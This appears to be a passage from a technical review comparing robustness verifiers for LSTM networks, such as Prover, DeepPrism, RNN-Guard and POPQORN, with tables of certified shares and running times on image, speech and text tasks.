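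Du and colleagues used Cert-RNN to test networks trained with different defenses. Two methods that train on adversarial examples increased provable robustness only slightly. A method that trains with interval bounds, and so optimizes the network to be easy to certify with constants, increased it significantly.

### Fixed planes against planes that suit the input

The two variants of Prover share their code, networks and hardware, so comparing them isolates the benefit of choosing planes to suit the property being proved. Ryou and colleagues took the first 100 correctly classified MNIST images for each network and let every pixel change by up to 0.01.

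| Frames | Units per layer | Layers | Certified, fixed planes | Certified, mixed planes | Time, mixed planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 s |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 s |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 s |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 92% | 93% | 27.0 s |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 s |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 s |

With one layer and four frames, mixing barely helps. Adding layers makes the results with fixed planes much worse, while those with mixed planes improve slightly, from 91 to 95 percent. Ryou and colleagues suggest that more layers give the search more weights to adjust. That can explain why mixing makes up for the losses, but the slight improvement may only reflect differences between the three trained networks.

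Mixing recovers less when frames are added than when layers are added. The mixed planes lose 28 percentage points when the number of frames rises from four to seven, and the search recovers only a little of what the fixed planes lose. More layers and more frames both lengthen the chain of relaxations, so the chain's length alone does not determine how much mixing can recover.

The perturbation size also affects the comparison. On the two-layer network, increasing it from 0.01 to 0.013 reduced the share certified with fixed planes from 73 to 39 percent, but mixed planes still certified 89 percent. In the speech tests, mixed planes certified about twice as many FSDD recordings as fixed planes at −70 dB. Nearly any sound bound succeeds at small perturbations and none does at very large ones, so a test can distinguish two methods only at sizes in between.

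Prover also handled a harder speech task, the Google Speech Commands dataset (GSC), with 35 possible words. The classifier had two LSTM layers of 50 units and was 80 percent accurate. With mixed planes, Prover certified 75 percent of recordings at −110 dB and 46 percent at −100 dB. The largest network in the paper, with four layers of 256 units, classified six kinds of human activity from motion sensors. Mixed planes again certified more inputs at every perturbation size. Certifying this network still took less time than certifying the speech classifiers, because the verifier had only five rival classes to rule out.

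GenBaB's splitting also works on LSTMs, but the gains reported earlier came from feedforward networks and don't carry over automatically.

### DeepPrism against Prover on one machine

Lin and colleagues' comparison comes closest to changing only the gate bound. They ran DeepPrism and Prover on the same computer with the same kind of backward substitution, and gave each verifier one upper and one lower plane per gate product. The two verifiers differ mainly in the quantity that the linear program minimizes. The comparison also includes RNN-Guard, a 2023 verifier that represents values by a refined form of zonotope, so its results reflect a different representation as well as different bounds.

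With every pixel allowed to change by 0.012, the verifiers certified the following shares of 100 MNIST images:

| Frames | Units per layer | Layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40% | 45% | 83% |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25% | 49% | 68% |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20% | 25% | 59% |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 53% | 81% | 88% |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62% | 86% | 93% |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7% | 14% | 53% |

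DeepPrism took 1.8 to 6.2 seconds, slightly longer than Prover, while RNN-Guard took 5.8 to 22.8 seconds.

Some of these differences look larger than the underlying differences in certified radius, because the share of images certified falls steeply as the perturbation grows near a typical image's certified radius. On the 7-frame network, a version of DeepPrism with several candidate planes certified 70 percent at 0.011 and 20 percent at 0.014. If the single-plane version falls at a similar rate, the difference between 53 and 14 percent corresponds to a certified radius about a quarter larger, which is a useful gain but much smaller than the nearly fourfold difference in shares.

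The gain is smaller and less consistent on speech and text. The text classifier labels film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes (RT) dataset as positive or negative. The classifier receives each word as a vector of numbers, and the perturbation changes those numbers.

| Data | Perturbation | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSC | −100 dB | 44% | 46% |
| GSC | −90 dB | 14% | 14% |
| FSDD | −90 dB | 86% | 88% |
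| FSDD | −80 dB | 70% | 72% |
| RT | 0.05 | 77% | 84% |
| RT | 0.07 | 48% | 59% |
| RT | 0.09 | 27% | 28% |

Prover's two FSDD results match the shares that Ryou and colleagues reported for fixed planes, which is some evidence that the baseline was set up properly. DeepPrism was also faster on GSC, taking about 15 seconds against 18.

The table leaves out RNN-Guard because one column of its published results is probably a copy of another. The results for film reviews and spoken digits are the same (51, 39, 27, 11 and 0 percent), although the data and perturbations are unrelated.

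### Why looser planes certified more

The MNIST results are surprising because DeepPrism's planes have a larger mean gap than Prover's. The reason may be that DeepPrism's planes overshoot less at the corners of the box, or that Prover's random sampling loosened its bounds. Running DeepPrism with and without its penalty on tilt would distinguish these explanations, but Lin and colleagues do not report such a test.

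The search for the weight α ran from 0, where the objective gives constants, to 1, where the tilt penalty disappears and the objective gives the planes of least mean gap. The search must therefore have produced data comparing the two on real LSTMs, with everything else equal. The paper publishes only the best value, 0.674, so it is unclear how much better this was than either extreme.

The choice of α may also make the comparison unfair, because Prover had no parameter tuned in this way. If the search for α used the same networks and images as the later tests, DeepPrism had an advantage that it would not have on a new network.

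The advantage also shrinks when both verifiers mix several planes for each input. Lin and colleagues conclude that the initial choice of planes then matters little, because the search reaches similar results from either starting point. DeepPrism still performs slightly better but takes longer.

### Finer divisions of the box

In the same setting, Lin and colleagues varied which parts of the box the verifier samples for its candidate planes. Prover samples from four triangles. The table shows the shares certified for two networks with 4 frames and 32 units per layer.

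| Division of the box | One layer, 0.014 | One layer, 0.020 | Two layers, 0.014 | Two layers, 0.020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves, one direction | 68% | 21% | 54% | 7% |
| Two halves, other direction | 71% | 21% | 86% | 28% |
| Four triangles | 70% | 23% | 72% | 20% |
| Four rectangles | 70% | 23% | 93% | 54% |
| Sixteen rectangles | 72% | 23% | 96% | 64% |

The division hardly matters with one layer, but with two layers rectangles are far better than triangles, and even the direction of a single cut changes the share by 32 points at 0.014. On that network, cutting along one of the two variables evidently helps more than cutting along the other. A verifier could test both directions on a few inputs before choosing a division.

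The published times for the finest divisions of the two-layer network are unreliable. All six times for nine rectangles are also listed for four rectangles on the three-layer network, and all six for sixteen rectangles are also listed for a network with 128 units. The one-layer network with 64 units gives a better idea of the running time. At a perturbation of 0.020, sixteen rectangles took about 50 seconds per image on that network and four triangles took about 17, and the share certified rose from 25 to 38 percent.

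On the 7-frame network, mixing planes from two triangles certified 37 percent at a perturbation of 0.011, while a single plane certified 53 percent at the larger perturbation of 0.012. This is hard to reconcile with the method, because the candidates for mixing include the plane for the whole box, so a perfect search should never do worse than the single plane. Either the search stopped at poor weights or the two tests differed in some other way, such as the images used. Differences of a few points in these tables are therefore not very reliable.

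### What the running times measure

The times reported per image measure different tasks. Prover with mixed planes took 348 seconds to search for the largest change to one frame that it could certify. Checking a single radius on a network of the same size took 32 seconds, so the search took about as long as eleven checks. DeepPrism's times of a few seconds are for single checks with fixed planes on a 2022 graphics card, so they aren't comparable with either figure.

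POPQORN's times also vary by source. Ko and colleagues ran the 1,000 samples on 16 Tesla K80 graphics processors, which took 4 hours with 4 frames and a day with 14. If all 16 were busy throughout, each sample took about 4 minutes of processor time with 4 frames and 23 minutes with 14. In the test by Ryou and colleagues, POPQORN took 36 minutes for 7 frames on a Tesla V100, a newer and faster model. A likely reason is that Ko and colleagues processed many inputs in parallel, which uses a graphics processor more fully than one input at a time. The 33-fold speed-up of Prover with fixed planes therefore holds for single inputs and could be smaller for a large batch.

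POPQORN needed far less hardware for vanilla networks than for LSTMs. Ko and colleagues finished all the non-LSTM experiments in about 10 hours on a single processor. Fitting planes presumably took most of the extra time for LSTMs.

### How much change the certificates allow

Even a high certified share can refer to very small changes. In 16-bit audio, the smallest step between two loudness values is about −90 dB relative to the loudest value the format can store. At −100 dB, where Prover certified 46 percent of GSC recordings, an attacker may change each sample by at most a third of such a step, so rounding the altered recording back to 16 bits would restore the original. The FSDD results at −80 and −70 dB cover larger changes, up to about 3 and 10 steps for a recording at full volume.

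For text, distance is measured between word vectors. Ko and colleagues certified single words in questions and found that the words with the smallest radii were often the ones a person would consider decisive. In a question about a location, for example, "mountain" was among the three most sensitive words. But a certificate covers replacing a word only if the new word's vector lies within the certified radius of the original. Lin and colleagues argue that their perturbations are meaningful because words with similar meanings have nearby vectors, but they don't report how many words, if any, lie within 0.05 of another. Before relying on such a certificate, one can compare the certified radius with the distance from each word to its nearest neighbour.
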